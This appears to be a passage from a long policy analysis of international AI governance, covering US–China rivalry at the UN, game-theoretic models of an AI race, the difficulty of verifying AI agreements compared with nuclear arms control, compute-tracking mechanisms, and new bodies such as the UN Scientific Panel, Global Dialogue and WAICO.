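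This contest explains why UN texts on AI devote so much space to access, and why China, which needs votes in the General Assembly, keeps putting it there. It explains American policy less well. The November chip rule would also require licences for shipments to Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia, Singapore and Brazil, according to a Wall Street Journal report quoted in Political Wire's *Commerce Moves to Crack Down On Chip Exports* (2026). Washington evidently put keeping the technology from China ahead of winning over developing countries, since the rule would make it harder for Indonesia and Brazil to buy American chips.

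Developing countries that put access to AI first can still support safety rules. Most of the 164 states that voted for the 2025 resolution on autonomous weapons were developing countries.

### Ideas about the state

The Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 objected to international governance efforts partly because they promoted "cultural agendas that do not align with American values". CSIS reported that the plan also warned of the Chinese Communist Party's growing influence over these efforts. An executive order issued with the plan told federal agencies to buy only language models that put accuracy and ideological neutrality first. Officials who worry about the politics of American models will not want a committee that includes China and Russia to write standards for them.

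The Chinese government worries that international rules based on human rights could be used to criticise its censorship and surveillance. That may be one reason its proposals stress each country's right to choose its own path.

Governments also mean different things by "sovereignty". In American speeches it means freedom from international bodies, while in Chinese speeches it includes freedom from foreign barriers to technology. According to CSIS, many developing countries at the UN used the word to claim a say over the new Scientific Panel, while Western states mostly wanted independent experts chosen on merit.

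The dispute over whether regulation harms innovation is also one of belief. According to the Chinese state broadcaster CGTN (2026), David Sacks, Trump's adviser on AI, wrote in 2026 that "unnecessary regulation is the biggest threat to innovation in America". China's record casts some doubt on that view, since China regulates algorithms and labels AI content but still produces more notable models than any country except the United States. Europe is less attached to regulation than American speeches suggest. In 2026 the European Union postponed the main duties for high-risk systems in its AI Act by sixteen months.

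Ideas about the state do not fully explain the split, because the democracies also disagree with one another. France and China both want states to write common rules at the UN, while Britain shares most American views on free speech but still wants independent checks on AI. All five permanent members of the Security Council belong to the G20, which in September 2026 issued a text on AI, industry and productivity (G20's *The AI Prosperity Compact* (2026)). Governments with very different ideas about the state can agree on economic growth, but their differences matter more when a text covers what people may say or who may inspect AI laboratories.

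### Domestic politics in the United States

Private companies produced 91% of the world's notable AI models in 2025, according to the Scientific Panel. Epoch AI estimates that five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) own more than 70% of all AI compute. If the United States promises to limit frontier AI, these companies and their customers will have to implement the limits.

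The Trump administration has so far preferred to ask AI developers for voluntary cooperation. In May 2026 Trump postponed signing an order on AI oversight because he had concerns about it, but he signed one less than two weeks later (O'Brien (2026), *Trump killed his own AI order, then quietly signed another one*). The order invites developers to give the government up to thirty days' access to their most capable models before release. Tanner and colleagues note that it expressly rules out mandatory licensing.

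On 29 September 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. "Super Intelligence" is the administration's new official name for all AI. The one-page accord commits the companies to four layers of checks, some by outside evaluators and some at board level (Basu, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, 2026). Trump called it "morally binding", but no law enforces it. Amodei signed but called it only "a start", while Sacks presented it as proof that the companies were taking responsibility. The White House was still considering whether to give it legal force (Open Magazine, *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*). On 3 December, the White House announced that the companies would hire outside auditors by the end of the month (Reuters, *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, 2026).

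The accord lets American officials tell other governments that the problem is under control. Those governments have little reason to be satisfied, because the accord contains no commitments to them and gives them no way to check the audits.

Companies do influence policy, but not all in the same direction. Amodei and Altman told the Security Council that the dangers of AI need international attention. CSIS reported that Microsoft and Meta took part in the 2025 launch of the Global Dialogue even though the US government stayed away. Meta used the occasion to recommend the American plan to other countries. A president who wanted an international agreement could find large companies to support it.

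The Senate is a harder obstacle. Under the US Constitution, the president can ratify a treaty only with the consent of two-thirds of the senators present. If all 100 vote, 34 can block it. In 1999 the Senate rejected the treaty banning all nuclear tests, 48 to 51, three years after President Clinton had signed it. The Senate approved the New START arms treaty in 2010 with 71 votes, four more than it would have needed if all 100 senators had voted. A president can make an agreement without the Senate, as Barack Obama did with Iran in 2015, but the next president can abandon it, as Trump did in 2018. Foreign negotiators know about the test-ban vote and the withdrawal from the Iran agreement, and will trust an American signature less because of them.

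Democrats won both houses of Congress in November 2026 and will take control in January 2027. Transformer's *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (2026) judged that strong AI legislation had become much more likely, though it would still need Trump's signature. The election helps the prospects for a treaty less, because the president negotiates treaties and decides whether to send them to the Senate, where Democrats would need many Republican votes to reach the required two-thirds. The United States could therefore adopt binding rules for its own companies well before it makes any binding promise to other countries.

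American domestic politics affects what China and Russia can expect to get from Washington, and for how long, but it cannot explain their positions.

### A race with two kinds of winner

Suppose two states each decide whether to race towards the most powerful AI or hold back. The table gives one state's payoffs, and the other state's are the same.

| | Rival restrains | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
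| This state restrains | 3 | 0 |
| This state races | 4 or 2 | 1 |

Suppose a state scores 4 if it races alone, 3 if both states hold back, 1 if both race, and 0 if it holds back alone. Each state then does better by racing, whatever its rival does, so both race and score 1 when they could have scored 3. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. Neither side can rely on a promise to hold back unless someone can enforce it, because each gains by cheating even when it is sure the other is honest.

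Now suppose that racing alone is worth only 2, because the winner may lose control of what it has built. A state that trusts its rival prefers to hold back, since mutual restraint is worth 3, but a state that expects its rival to race still does better by racing. Let *p* be the chance that the rival restrains. Restraint is worth 3*p* on average and racing is worth 2*p* + (1 − *p*), or 1 + *p*, so restraint is better when *p* is above one half. This is a trust dilemma. A state has no wish to race against a rival that holds back, so it needs only enough confidence that the rival will do so.

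Whether racing alone is worth 4 or 2 depends on how likely the winner is to lose control. If a lone winner gets 4 when it keeps control and nothing when it doesn't, and the chance of losing control is *q*, then racing alone is worth 4(1 − *q*), and restraint is better only when *p* is greater than 1/(4*q*). At *q* = 50%, the threshold is one half. At 30%, a state would need to be about 83% sure that its rival will also hold back. At 25% or less, no amount of trust makes restraint the better choice. Two governments with identical interests can therefore disagree about which game they are in because one is more confident that its engineers can keep control.

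In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue that a race to superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds people at nearly all mental tasks, would be a trust dilemma. They start from the belief of the race's supporters that the first state to get superintelligence would gain a decisive military advantage, even over nuclear-armed rivals. If so, they argue, those rivals would have good reason to attack the project's data centres before it succeeded, or to steal the results. The advantage would be decisive only if AI improved very suddenly, which would leave little time to learn how to control it. The few people in charge of such a system could also overpower their own country's courts and legislature as easily as they could a foreign army. A state would benefit from winning the race only if it survived all three dangers.

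In one example, each side gets 10 if both show restraint and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. Restraint is then the better choice whenever the chance that the rival also shows restraint is above one in nine, so even quite imperfect checks would be enough. But the 10 is an illustrative value, not a measured one, and the low threshold depends on it.

*The Manhattan Trap* also contains a good objection to its own conclusion. If the United States were about to develop superintelligence, it might see a 10% chance of losing control of it, but a 20% chance that, if it held back, China would get there and either lose control or dominate everyone else. A government concerned only with its own survival would go ahead. Katzke and Futerman reply that the two states could agree to stop before either reaches that point. Their reply is sound, but it depends on the states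 agreeing in time, and both have moved closer to superintelligence in the two years since.

A second difficulty is that leaders may believe the AI race is worth winning but dismiss its dangers. In July 2026 Trump said of AI that "whoever wins that race is probably going to win", and Kratsios had earlier dismissed existential risks as an ideological fixation. A government that holds both views believes it is in a prisoner's dilemma. Its rival will then race too, even if it is far more worried about losing control of AI, because holding back alone would gain it nothing.

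Beijing may also be pursuing a different goal. Zhu Min, a former deputy governor of China's central bank, said in 2026 that China's advantage lay in using AI in its factories, and "was never about building the largest model". If AI's benefits spread gradually through the economy, no country gains a decisive advantage, and the argument of *The Manhattan Trap* does not apply. Katzke and Futerman accept that arms control for AI in general is unlikely, because its military and civilian uses are too hard to tell apart, but they expect a superintelligence project to be distinguishable from ordinary business. That is harder to believe now than it was in 2024, because the companies trying to build superintelligence use much the same data centres and models to serve paying customers.

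The game also leaves out who is ahead when the race stops. Giving each side a payoff of 3 for mutual restraint assumes that they value a halt equally, but China would accept second place and the United States would give up the chance to extend its lead. Washington and Beijing probably share an interest in avoiding an AI that neither can control, but their interests conflict over the terms on which to stop. That conflict will be easier to settle the more evenly matched they are.

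### Why American policy changed in 2025

By the end of 2024 the United States had signed or led several international texts on AI. On 20 January 2025, his first day back in office, Trump revoked the Biden order that had required AI companies to share safety test results with the government. The refusals in Paris and at the Security Council followed within nine months.

The conditions that might explain such a change had barely moved. The American share of AI supercomputing was about 70% at the start of 2019 and 75% in March 2025, according to *Trends in AI Supercomputers*. The chip controls were more than two years old, developing countries were asking for the same things as before, and a treaty still needed two-thirds of the Senate. AI was as dual-use in February 2025 as in December 2024. But the government had changed, and with it the views of the people in charge about regulation and international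 bodies, so the best explanation is domestic politics combined with ideas about the state.

The American change of direction began before the Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model. The Republican Party had promised to repeal Biden's executive order on AI in its platform of July 2024, and R1 came out on the day of Trump's inauguration in January 2025. The release led many Americans to conclude that their country's lead was smaller than they had thought, and this may well have hardened the administration's position over the following months.

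The change of party does not fully explain American policy, because Trump's first administration endorsed the OECD's AI principles in 2019 and helped found the Global Partnership on AI in 2020. Both imposed very few obligations, and few people in Washington then thought AI would decide the balance of power with China, though many did by 2025. Trump's views have also shifted since, as his remarks about guardrails and the September accord show, so American policy may depend on events as well as elections.

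Unequal capability and distrust better explain what stayed the same. Biden's officials tightened the chip controls while supporting resolutions at the UN, and neither his administration nor Trump's offered other countries the right to inspect American laboratories. A president elected in 2028 could start signing declarations again within weeks of taking office. It would be much harder to get an inspection treaty through the Senate or to persuade China to open its data centres in return.

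## Is AI harder than nuclear technology to put under a verified agreement?

Even if the Senate approved an AI inspection treaty, the United States would need a way to check that China was complying. AI is harder to check than nuclear technology, but how much harder depends on what the treaty limits. Inspectors could start counting large data centres with existing methods, but they have no accepted way to establish what a rival's chips have been used for or what its best model can do.

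### Why arms control is rare

According to Coe and Vaynman's *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (2019), governments spent about $2.7 trillion on their armed forces in 2016. Rivals could in principle negotiate the same balance of power that an arms race would give them, and save the money. The usual explanation for why they don't is that each side fears the other will cheat. Coe and Vaynman think this is incomplete, because a state can prove its honesty by letting inspectors in. They blame the transparency-security trade-off, which Stalin's closed state also faced in 1946. Inspection must reveal enough to deter cheating, but not so much that the inspecting state is tempted to exploit what it learns.

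An example with invented numbers shows how this can rule out a deal. Suppose an agreement saves each side 10 compared with an arms race. A state that cheats gains a further 20 if undetected and loses 15 if caught. If the chance of detection is *p*, cheating brings 20(1 − *p*) − 15*p* on average, or 20 − 35*p*. This is negative when *p* exceeds 20/35, so inspection deters cheating if the chance of detection is above about 57%.

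Suppose medium inspection catches 60% of cheating and reveals secrets worth 4. Neither side can expect to gain by cheating, and each is still 6 better off than in an arms race, so a deal is possible. Now suppose the weapon is easier to hide, and medium inspection catches only 40%. A state that cheats can then expect to gain 6. Only intrusive inspection would deter cheating, but it reveals secrets worth 12, which is more than the agreement saves. No deal is possible, although both states would be better off if neither raced and neither had to prove it.

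The example treats the harm from lost secrets as fixed. In Coe and Vaynman's model, the inspecting state may use what it sees to attack or to build better weapons, and the other state refuses inspection because it expects this. If inspection revealed nothing except cheating, a deal would always be possible in the model, however tempting it was to cheat, because the two sides could add inspectors until cheating was no longer worthwhile. When inspection also reveals secrets, a larger gain from cheating makes agreement harder. If undetected cheating gained 60 in the example, inspectors would need to catch 80% of it. Governments that expect AI to decide the balance of power would therefore need to see a great deal of each other's work.

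Between the world wars, the naval powers limited their battleships without inspectors. A battleship took years to build, usually in the open, where spies could see it. The same governments failed to limit military aircraft, because a factory making civilian planes could switch to bombers and only inspectors could have kept track. Britain resisted inspection partly because it would have exposed the "bareness of the cupboard", as the First Lord of the Admiralty described the country's depleted stocks of war material.

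Saddam Hussein's government in Iraq had suspended its weapons programmes by 1996, though it planned to resume them once sanctions ended. It still obstructed inspectors, almost always at sites such as the presidential palaces and the offices of a security service that both concealed weapons work and guarded Saddam. Washington was trying to have him overthrown, and the CIA reportedly used inspection visits to coordinate with plotters. Senior American officials mistook the obstruction for evidence of hidden weapons, and the United States invaded in 2003. An AI company that turned inspectors away might likewise be hiding a forbidden project, or only military and commercial work in the same building.

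Negotiators can sometimes reduce the trade-off. In the early 1980s, the United States proposed "anytime anywhere" inspections of Soviet missile plants, then concluded that it could not accept such inspections of its own plants. For the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, it proposed access to only one production plant, where a sensor would show whether a missile leaving the plant was of the banned type without revealing technical details of the permitted ones. Soviet leaders had meanwhile decided that their generals' secrecy protected waste and incompetence more than military strength.

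### Where nuclear technology and AI fall

*Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe 2023) uses two properties of a technology to explain when the trade-off is severe. Distinguishability is how easily an outsider can tell its military use from its civilian use. Integration is how widely the armed forces and the civilian economy use it. Inspectors have to look more closely when the two uses resemble each other, and they see more unrelated secrets when the technology is widely used. In the invented example, low distinguishability would cut the detection rate from 60% to 40%, and high integration would make each inspection expose more unrelated secrets.

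They sorted twenty-four weapons technologies by these properties and examined what agreements states had reached or failed to reach on each. The table lists some of their cases.

| | Few uses | Many uses |
|---|---|---|
| **Military and civilian forms look different** | Long-range missiles after 1970: several agreements, at first without inspectors | Warships: limits between the wars, which states checked through their own intelligence |
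| **Military and civilian forms look alike** | Nuclear technology: agreements with intrusive inspection | Spacecraft after 1970, drones and cyber weapons: almost no agreements |

Civilian and military nuclear technology look alike. A plant that enriches uranium for power stations can also enrich it for bombs, and a country follows much the same path to either until it starts building the weapon. Governments therefore needed inspectors inside the plants, and they could tolerate those inspectors because nuclear technology has few other uses and is usually kept separate from everything else. In 1967 West German officials worried that Soviet inspectors would steal industrial secrets, but they did not mention any military risk beyond the nuclear programme.

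Vaynman and Volpe call the bottom right corner of the table the "dead zone". Space technology moved into it during the 1970s, when civilian spacecraft became able to manoeuvre and dock with other objects in orbit. A craft that can dock with a satellite to repair it can also sabotage it. In talks on banning anti-satellite weapons, Soviet negotiators repeatedly asked to include the American Space Shuttle, which Washington considered civilian. Inspections might have settled the matter, but the Reagan administration told Congress in 1984 that they could reveal too much about American space systems. Three rounds of talks between 1978 and 1989 failed.

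The study's twenty-four cases covered only weapons and the vehicles that carry them, so AI was not among them, but Vaynman and Volpe predict in their conclusion that it will fall in the dead zone. An army's model may look just like a company's, so inspectors would need to examine its inner workings, which could reveal secrets about every other system that uses similar software.

The prediction is plausible, but it rests on few cases. The most favourable corner of the table contains only two, long-range rockets after 1970 and the first satellites, and the dead zone contains five. A technology's place in the table can also change. Long-range missiles were hard to tell from space rockets in the early 1960s, when both stood on similar launch pads, but became easy to distinguish once they were put in underground silos. AI developers could similarly make military AI easier to tell from civilian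 AI by keeping military work in its own data centres.

Katzke and Futerman think a superintelligence project would be easier to put under an agreement than AI in general, partly because a project that has not yet produced anything cannot be integrated into the economy. They suggest that states keep the largest training clusters separate from the computers that run military AI, so that inspectors of one would learn little about the other. They also expect governments to accept more exposure because the benefit of a deal would be so large. In the invented example, a deal worth 30 to each side would still be worth making after subtracting 12 for intrusive inspection. This is a good argument for governments that share Katzke and Futerman's fear of a race, but it would do little to persuade a government that thinks it can win safely.

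### Nuclear material and AI compared

Inspectors can weigh plutonium and measure its radiation. Fujimoto and Benz (2026) point out in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* that nuclear verification depends on physical measurements that trained experts from either side can repeat. Under the 1987 missile treaty, for example, inspectors measured neutrons to tell a banned Soviet missile from a permitted one that looked the same from outside. No comparable instrument exists for AI. Researchers are trying to predict a model's behavior from its internal calculations, but their methods do not yet produce evidence that all experts in the field would accept, let alone experts from rival governments.

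A model is also a file that its owner can copy without moving the original, so an inspector who finds the original in place cannot rule out that a copy has been taken elsewhere. The largest models take up terabytes, which may make copying them somewhat easier to notice. But no detector at a border would pick up a model, and radiation detectors would not pick up chips either.

Private ownership is usually listed as a second disadvantage, because a government that signs a treaty must first make its AI companies obey it, but it can make inspection easier. Coe and Vaynman argue that inspectors threaten a country less when civilian firms own the sites and a free press already reports on the country's affairs. American AI companies fit that description better than Soviet nuclear weapons plants did, while China's government, which controls its press, would risk more from an inspection. The advantage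 shrinks as companies take on defence work. Fujimoto and Benz describe several partnerships between AI developers and arms manufacturers, each of which puts more military secrets near the models an inspector would want to see.

Nuclear powers usually tested their bombs, and other states could detect the explosions from far away. A laboratory can finish a dangerous model without producing any comparable signal. *The Tragedy of Productivity* (Dasdan, 2026) adds that people may not know which capabilities are dangerous until a model already has them. A model's abilities can also grow after training, when its owner lets it use more computing power on each problem, and an inspector who checked only the training run would miss that.

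Technical limits written into an AI agreement would also go out of date quickly. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) reports that the computing power behind frontier models has doubled about every six months. Developers also keep finding ways to get the same performance from less computing power. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations, and that threshold becomes a worse guide to danger each year. The International Atomic Energy Agency has not had this problem with its threshold of 8 kilograms of plutonium. The Non-Proliferation Treaty took ten years from Ireland's first proposal to signature. If an AI treaty took as long and computing power kept doubling at the same rate, the largest training runs would use about a million times as much computing power by the time it was signed.

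Dasdan compares AI with nuclear, biological and chemical weapons on eight dimensions and finds AI less favourable for agreement on most of them. One reason is that chemical and biological weapons are unreliable and often less useful than conventional ones, so armies gave up little by renouncing them. The ratings are one author's judgement in a preliminary paper, and they assume that advanced AI threatens everyone if developers neglect safety. The point about usefulness does not depend on that assumption, since no government sees AI as a weapon it could easily give up.

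### What inspectors could count

Supporters of verification reply that inspectors should check hardware rather than software. Training a frontier model takes huge numbers of advanced chips, which are expensive, use a lot of electricity and come from few factories. In 2023 fewer than two dozen plants could make chips at or near the advanced level, and TSMC, Samsung and Intel dominated the most advanced production. A treaty could require a record of where chips are and visits to verify it, roughly as the Agency does for uranium.

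Several kinds of verification follow from this. A registry would give each advanced chip an identity and track it from manufacture to disposal. Inspectors could check the registry against the chips in a data centre, while satellite images and electricity use could point to undeclared sites. Chips could also record how much computing they have done and produce evidence that outsiders can check. Ideally, this evidence would show only one thing about a model, such as whether its training run stayed below a limit. The sensor at the missile plant provided similarly limited evidence for the 1987 treaty.

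Ansari reviewed the published research in April 2026 and rated how ready twenty such mechanisms were. The table shows those that matter most for a treaty.

| Method | What it could establish | Readiness in April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Visits to data centres and chip factories | Whether declared machines are there | Usable now |
| Monitoring electricity use | Whether a site does large-scale computing, but not reliably what kind | Usable now for rough detection |
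| Chip registry | Who holds the chips | Near-term engineering |
| Location checks on chips | Roughly where a chip is | Near-term engineering in software |
| Metering built into chips | How much computing a chip has done | Needs research and development |
| Cryptographic proof of training | Whether a model came from the declared process | Needs research and development |
| Shared control, where several governments must approve a large training run | That no party started one alone | Speculative |

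Some near-term methods look cheap. A chip could show roughly where it is by answering signals from servers at known locations, since no reply can travel faster than light. Ansari cites an estimate that setting up and running such a network would cost under $1 million over several years.

Most of the methods that would show what chips are doing are much further away. Leading chip companies would need between eighteen months and four years to develop built-in metering, and replacing enough old chips with new ones would take about four more years. Ansari puts the total for the most important mechanisms at six to eight years or more, which means the early to mid-2030s even if work had begun in earnest in 2026. The tools might no longer be enough by then, because the same paper estimates that between about 2032 and 2036 chipmaking could spread beyond today's few producers and training could become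 less dependent on large single sites.

That deadline matters more if the United States and its allies want to impose special chips on an unwilling China, because they would need to keep control of chip production. If China joined an agreement, it could declare its own chip factories and open them to inspection, so its progress in chipmaking would be less of a problem. Training that no longer needs large data centres would be a problem in both cases, because inspectors would have nothing conspicuous to visit. Katzke and Futerman expressed this reservation about their own proposal.

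The ratings come from one researcher's reading of public work, no panel of experts checked them, and secret projects may be further along. They measure whether a method would work technically, not whether anyone would accept it. Ansari rates visits to data centres as usable now, but no great power has agreed to admit foreign inspectors for this purpose. The paper sensibly allows for hardware that can be tampered with, as long as tampering leaves traces, as it does with the Agency's seals on nuclear containers.

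A treaty that covered only the number and location of a country's advanced chips could therefore rely on methods that exist or soon will. It would also expose fewer secrets than one that covered what the chips were used for. But inspectors would learn less from a count of chips than from a count of plutonium, because plutonium has few peaceful uses, while a large data centre may be training a dangerous model, serving millions of office workers or forecasting the weather.

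Governments could avoid having to check how data centres are used by limiting all large ones. Coe and Vaynman imagine a similar rule for the period between the world wars, in which the great powers banned the manufacture of all motor vehicles. That ban would have been easier to verify because nobody would have had to tell a lorry from a troop carrier, but it would have destroyed a useful industry. A low limit on computing power would do similar damage today. A high limit, which would constrain only the few companies and governments with the largest sites, is easier to imagine in a treaty, but it would need frequent revision as developers learned to do more with less computing power.

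### What the nuclear comparison is good for

*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. They cover the early years of a new technology, rivalry between states, international institutions and agreements, and safety rules within one country. The objections to the comparison are similar across the works: AI is software, it changes quickly, private companies build it, and outsiders struggle to monitor it. Governments also disagree about how dangerous AI is, whereas Hiroshima made the destructive power of the atomic bomb clear.

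Hatz argues that these differences weaken the nuclear comparison less than critics suppose, because many authors use it for purposes other than copying a nuclear institution. Some borrow concepts, as when one group adapted mutual assured destruction into a theory in which rival states deter each other from seeking AI dominance by threatening to sabotage each other's projects. Others look for mistakes to avoid. The philosopher Toby Ord, for example, noted that Soviet spies got into the wartime bomb project, and concluded that AI developers should not postpone safety work in the hope that secrecy will keep rivals far behind. A third group uses history to make bold ideas respectable, arguing that if serious people in 1946 could propose international ownership of dangerous nuclear plants, it is not absurd to discuss something similar for computing power.

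This is a fair defence of the scholarship. It is a much weaker defence of the proposal governments hear most often, an "IAEA for AI", because that proposal does depend on the two technologies being alike. The 43 works may also make the comparison look more useful than it is, because Hatz left out writing that discussed the analogy without examining a nuclear case or theory in enough depth, and some of the sharpest criticism has appeared in magazines and newspapers.

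Several of the reviewed authors doubt that anyone could check AI as thoroughly as nuclear material. But Mauricio Baker, who studied nuclear arms control in 2023, thought the difficulties could be reduced to a level that nuclear negotiators had managed, provided governments concentrated on chips and prepared verification methods in advance. Ansari's ratings suggest that much of that preparation still had not been done three years later.

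### How much does technology explain?

Coe and Vaynman attribute most failures of arms control to the difficulty of safe inspection. They argue that domestic fights over treaties are so bitter because no inspection that satisfies one country's hawks is acceptable to the other's. Nuclear history supports them only in part. Plutonium and uranium had the same physical properties in 1946 as in 1968, but the superpowers took those twenty-two years to agree on a treaty with inspections, and even then the inspectors went mainly to other countries. The main changes over that period were in the number of countries with the bomb or close to it, and in how Washington and Moscow saw their own interests.

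Technology mattered more for missiles. The United States and the Soviet Union failed to agree on a freeze in 1964 but agreed to limit long-range missiles in 1972. Coe and Vaynman credit better spy satellites, while Vaynman and Volpe credit the growing difference between missiles in silos and rockets for space flight. On either account, the two governments could now check an agreement that they couldn't have checked in 1964. Vaynman and Volpe acknowledge that the Cuban missile crisis and the more equal size of the two arsenals had also made both governments want an agreement.

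Political change can also affect how risky inspection seems. The missiles covered by the 1987 treaty were no easier to find than they had been in 1983, but Moscow had new leaders who trusted their own military less. In a later book, Vaynman argues more generally that uncertainty after a change of leader, or during social unrest, can create an opportunity for arms control, according to New Books Network's *Jane Vaynman, "Enemies in Agreement"* (2026). An analysis in War on the Rocks finds that states have reached such agreements in tense periods as well as calm ones. Bad relations between Washington and Beijing do not by themselves rule out an agreement.

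Most of the AI governance proposals that the permanent members of the UN Security Council have fought over would need no inspectors. The United States voted against appointing forty scientists to a panel that can only write reports, and Russia voted against informal talks on military AI. The difficulty of inspecting data centres does not explain either vote, unless those governments feared that a weak body would grow into a strong one. Kratsios's warning about dialogue that drifts towards global governance suggests that the United States did fear this, but that is still an objection to being governed, which better inspection tools would not remove.

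Technology better explains why even the governments most in favour of oversight have left the details vague. France and Britain both want more of it, but neither has said which foreign inspectors could enter which laboratories or what they could see. Neither China nor the United States has offered to open its own laboratories. If Washington and Beijing decided next year to limit frontier AI, they could begin by counting each other's largest data centres, but they would probably have to wait until the 2030s for chips that could reliably show what those data centres were running.

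## What is being built while the permanent members disagree?

Disagreement among the permanent members of the Security Council has not stopped governments from founding AI institutions, but it has kept them all weak. The UN has created a panel that writes reports and a forum where governments talk. China and the United States have each formed a coalition, and Britain wants the G20 to agree on principles. None of the institutions now forming is responsible for counting or inspecting data centres.

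### The Scientific Panel and the Global Dialogue

Under the UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025), the Scientific Panel produces one report a year, which must be "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive". Its forty members review existing research and do not test models themselves. They serve in a personal capacity and were chosen from more than 2,600 candidates, according to *UN Global Dialogue opens with urgent call for safe and inclusive AI* (2026), a press release from ITU, the UN's telecommunications agency.

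Bengio and his co-chair, the Filipino journalist Maria Ressa, presented the first report in July 2026. They made no policy recommendations because they thought these would politicise the Panel's evidence, as Tanner and colleagues noted. This makes the Panel harder to attack, which is useful because the United States has already accused it of overreach. But the report warned that it may be too late to act by the time the evidence about AI is clear, and the Panel cannot tell governments what to do in the meantime.

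The Global Dialogue has even less authority. *Guidance for the New Global Dialogue on AI Governance* (Camelli and de Mooij, 2026) describes a format in which governments, companies and scientists exchange views for two days a year but do not negotiate. The Assembly gave the Dialogue no new money from the regular budget, so it depends on voluntary contributions and on help from existing UN offices.

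The first session, in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026, drew thousands of people, but the counts differ. The co-chairs' summary reports more than 3,000 participants, including delegations from 163 countries and over 60 ministers, according to CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published*. The Global Network Initiative's *Reflections on the Inaugural UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* (2026) reports 2,200 people from over 100 countries, and *The EU at the AI for Good 2026 Summit* (2026), from the European Union's diplomatic service (EEAS), reports more than 4,200 from over 170. By the co-chairs' count, at least 30 of the UN's 193 members sent no delegation.

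The United States attended the UN's first Global AI Dialogue five months after voting against the Panel's appointment. Other countries sent ministers, but Washington sent Katie Strickland, a senior adviser in the White House science office. Richardson (2026), who was there, reports in *The First UN Global AI Dialogue* that Strickland told delegates that companies often understand AI better than governments do and should help shape the standards. Sending an adviser carried little political risk and let Washington argue against heavy regulation in front of most of the world's governments without endorsing the forum.

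China used the session to present its cheap open-source models as a public good that could reduce global inequality, according to TNW's *29 countries sign a treaty to establish the World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026). France spoke through the European Union, which gave one statement for all its members (EEAS, *Global Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence Governance*, 2026). The EU wanted a credible, independent scientific baseline and warned against a race to the bottom.

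The co-chairs' conclusions are closer to governments' main priority in the consultations, capacity-building, than to the other groups' emphasis on safety. The UN Innovation Network's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* lists four areas where the co-chairs saw agreement emerging: AI's promise for development, the gaps in capacity between countries, human rights and the protection of children, and the need for governments to work together. None of the four is about limits on frontier AI or outside testing of it. Since nobody negotiated the co-chairs' summary, no government is committed even to those points.

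Camelli and de Mooij had hoped for more, proposing six months before the session that the first two meetings work towards a Global AI Governance Roadmap, a single framework with annexes on separate subjects. One annex would set out a common way to test frontier models, and another would help poorer countries get computing power. Combining them is sensible because each would attract governments that care little about the other. But the Dialogue is not allowed to negotiate, so governments would have to write the roadmap elsewhere or persuade the Assembly to change the rules.

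A more modest proposal from Geneva, the "Dialogue of Dialogues", would link existing initiatives without creating a regulator above them. Costa Rica suggested aiming for at least shared terms, comparable risk categories, compatible incident reports and tests that work in several languages by 2027. A developer in a small country could then show that a product meets the rules in several markets without paying for certification in each. Chatham House supports the proposal but accepts that it cannot constrain the United States or China.

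The Dialogue's second session will take place in New York in May 2027, alongside a UN review of the Global Digital Compact, the 2024 agreement that called for both bodies. The Panel has a three-year mandate, but the Assembly has so far authorised the Dialogue to meet only once more, according to participants in the discussion that Tanner and colleagues summarised. More than 500 of the written submissions included a request to continue the process, so somebody will probably propose an extension.

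The United States could demand a vote on that proposal but could not veto it, and would probably lose as heavily as it did over the Panel. The greater danger for the Dialogue is a quarrel among its supporters, like the one over Russia's draft in November 2026. If Russia or China tries to attach technology transfer to the renewal, many of the governments that objected then may do so again.

### Money, withdrawals and a new Secretary-General

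The General Assembly can vote to continue the Dialogue, but it cannot make governments pay their UN contributions on time. In January 2026 Guterres warned member states that the UN faced "imminent financial collapse". The United States, whose share of the regular budget is 22%, then owed more than $2 billion. The Assembly had already cut that budget from $3.72 billion in 2025 to $3.45 billion in 2026. The Dialogue had no allocation of its own, but some of the offices that support it did, and their funding could be cut.

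In January 2026 Trump also ordered the United States to withdraw from 66 international organisations, including the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, which reviews climate research much as the Scientific Panel reviews research on AI. The United States will also leave UNESCO, the UN's education and culture agency, at the end of December 2026. UNESCO and the ITU coordinated the first session of the Dialogue, so by May 2027 the United States will no longer belong to one of the organisers.

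The United States has stayed in the ITU, whose technical standards matter to American companies. The Dialogue is harder to leave, because it has no membership apart from the UN's own and no treaty to withdraw from. The United States can still skip its meetings or send a junior official.

American companies have been less reluctant than their government to work with the UN on AI. In July 2026 the head of the ITU, Rwanda's president and Salesforce's chief executive launched the AI for Good Global Commission. Its roughly 44 members include heads of state, UN officials and executives such as Jensen Huang of Nvidia and Andy Jassy of Amazon. The Commission's priority is the 2.2 billion people still offline. Those people are also potential customers, so the executives' participation is weak evidence that they would accept UN oversight.

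Guterres leaves office on 31 December 2026. He has asked for common baselines and independent oversight of frontier AI, and his successor may not. Chatham House points out that a new Secretary-General could make the Dialogue a low priority but cannot abolish it, because the General Assembly created it. The permanent members influence the choice of successor, because the Assembly appoints a Secretary-General only on the Security Council's recommendation and any of the five can veto a candidate. Someone who had promised to build a strong AI regulator would have had trouble avoiding a veto from Washington, and perhaps from Moscow.

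### WAICO

China has meanwhile founded an organisation that has a treaty and a headquarters and will eventually have its own income. On 16 July 2026 its foreign minister, Wang Yi, signed the agreement establishing WAICO in Shanghai. China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs reported 29 signatories that day (*Signing Ceremony of the Agreement on the Establishment*, 2026). TNW's regional breakdown totals 28 and does not name China, which may be why some reports gave the lower figure.

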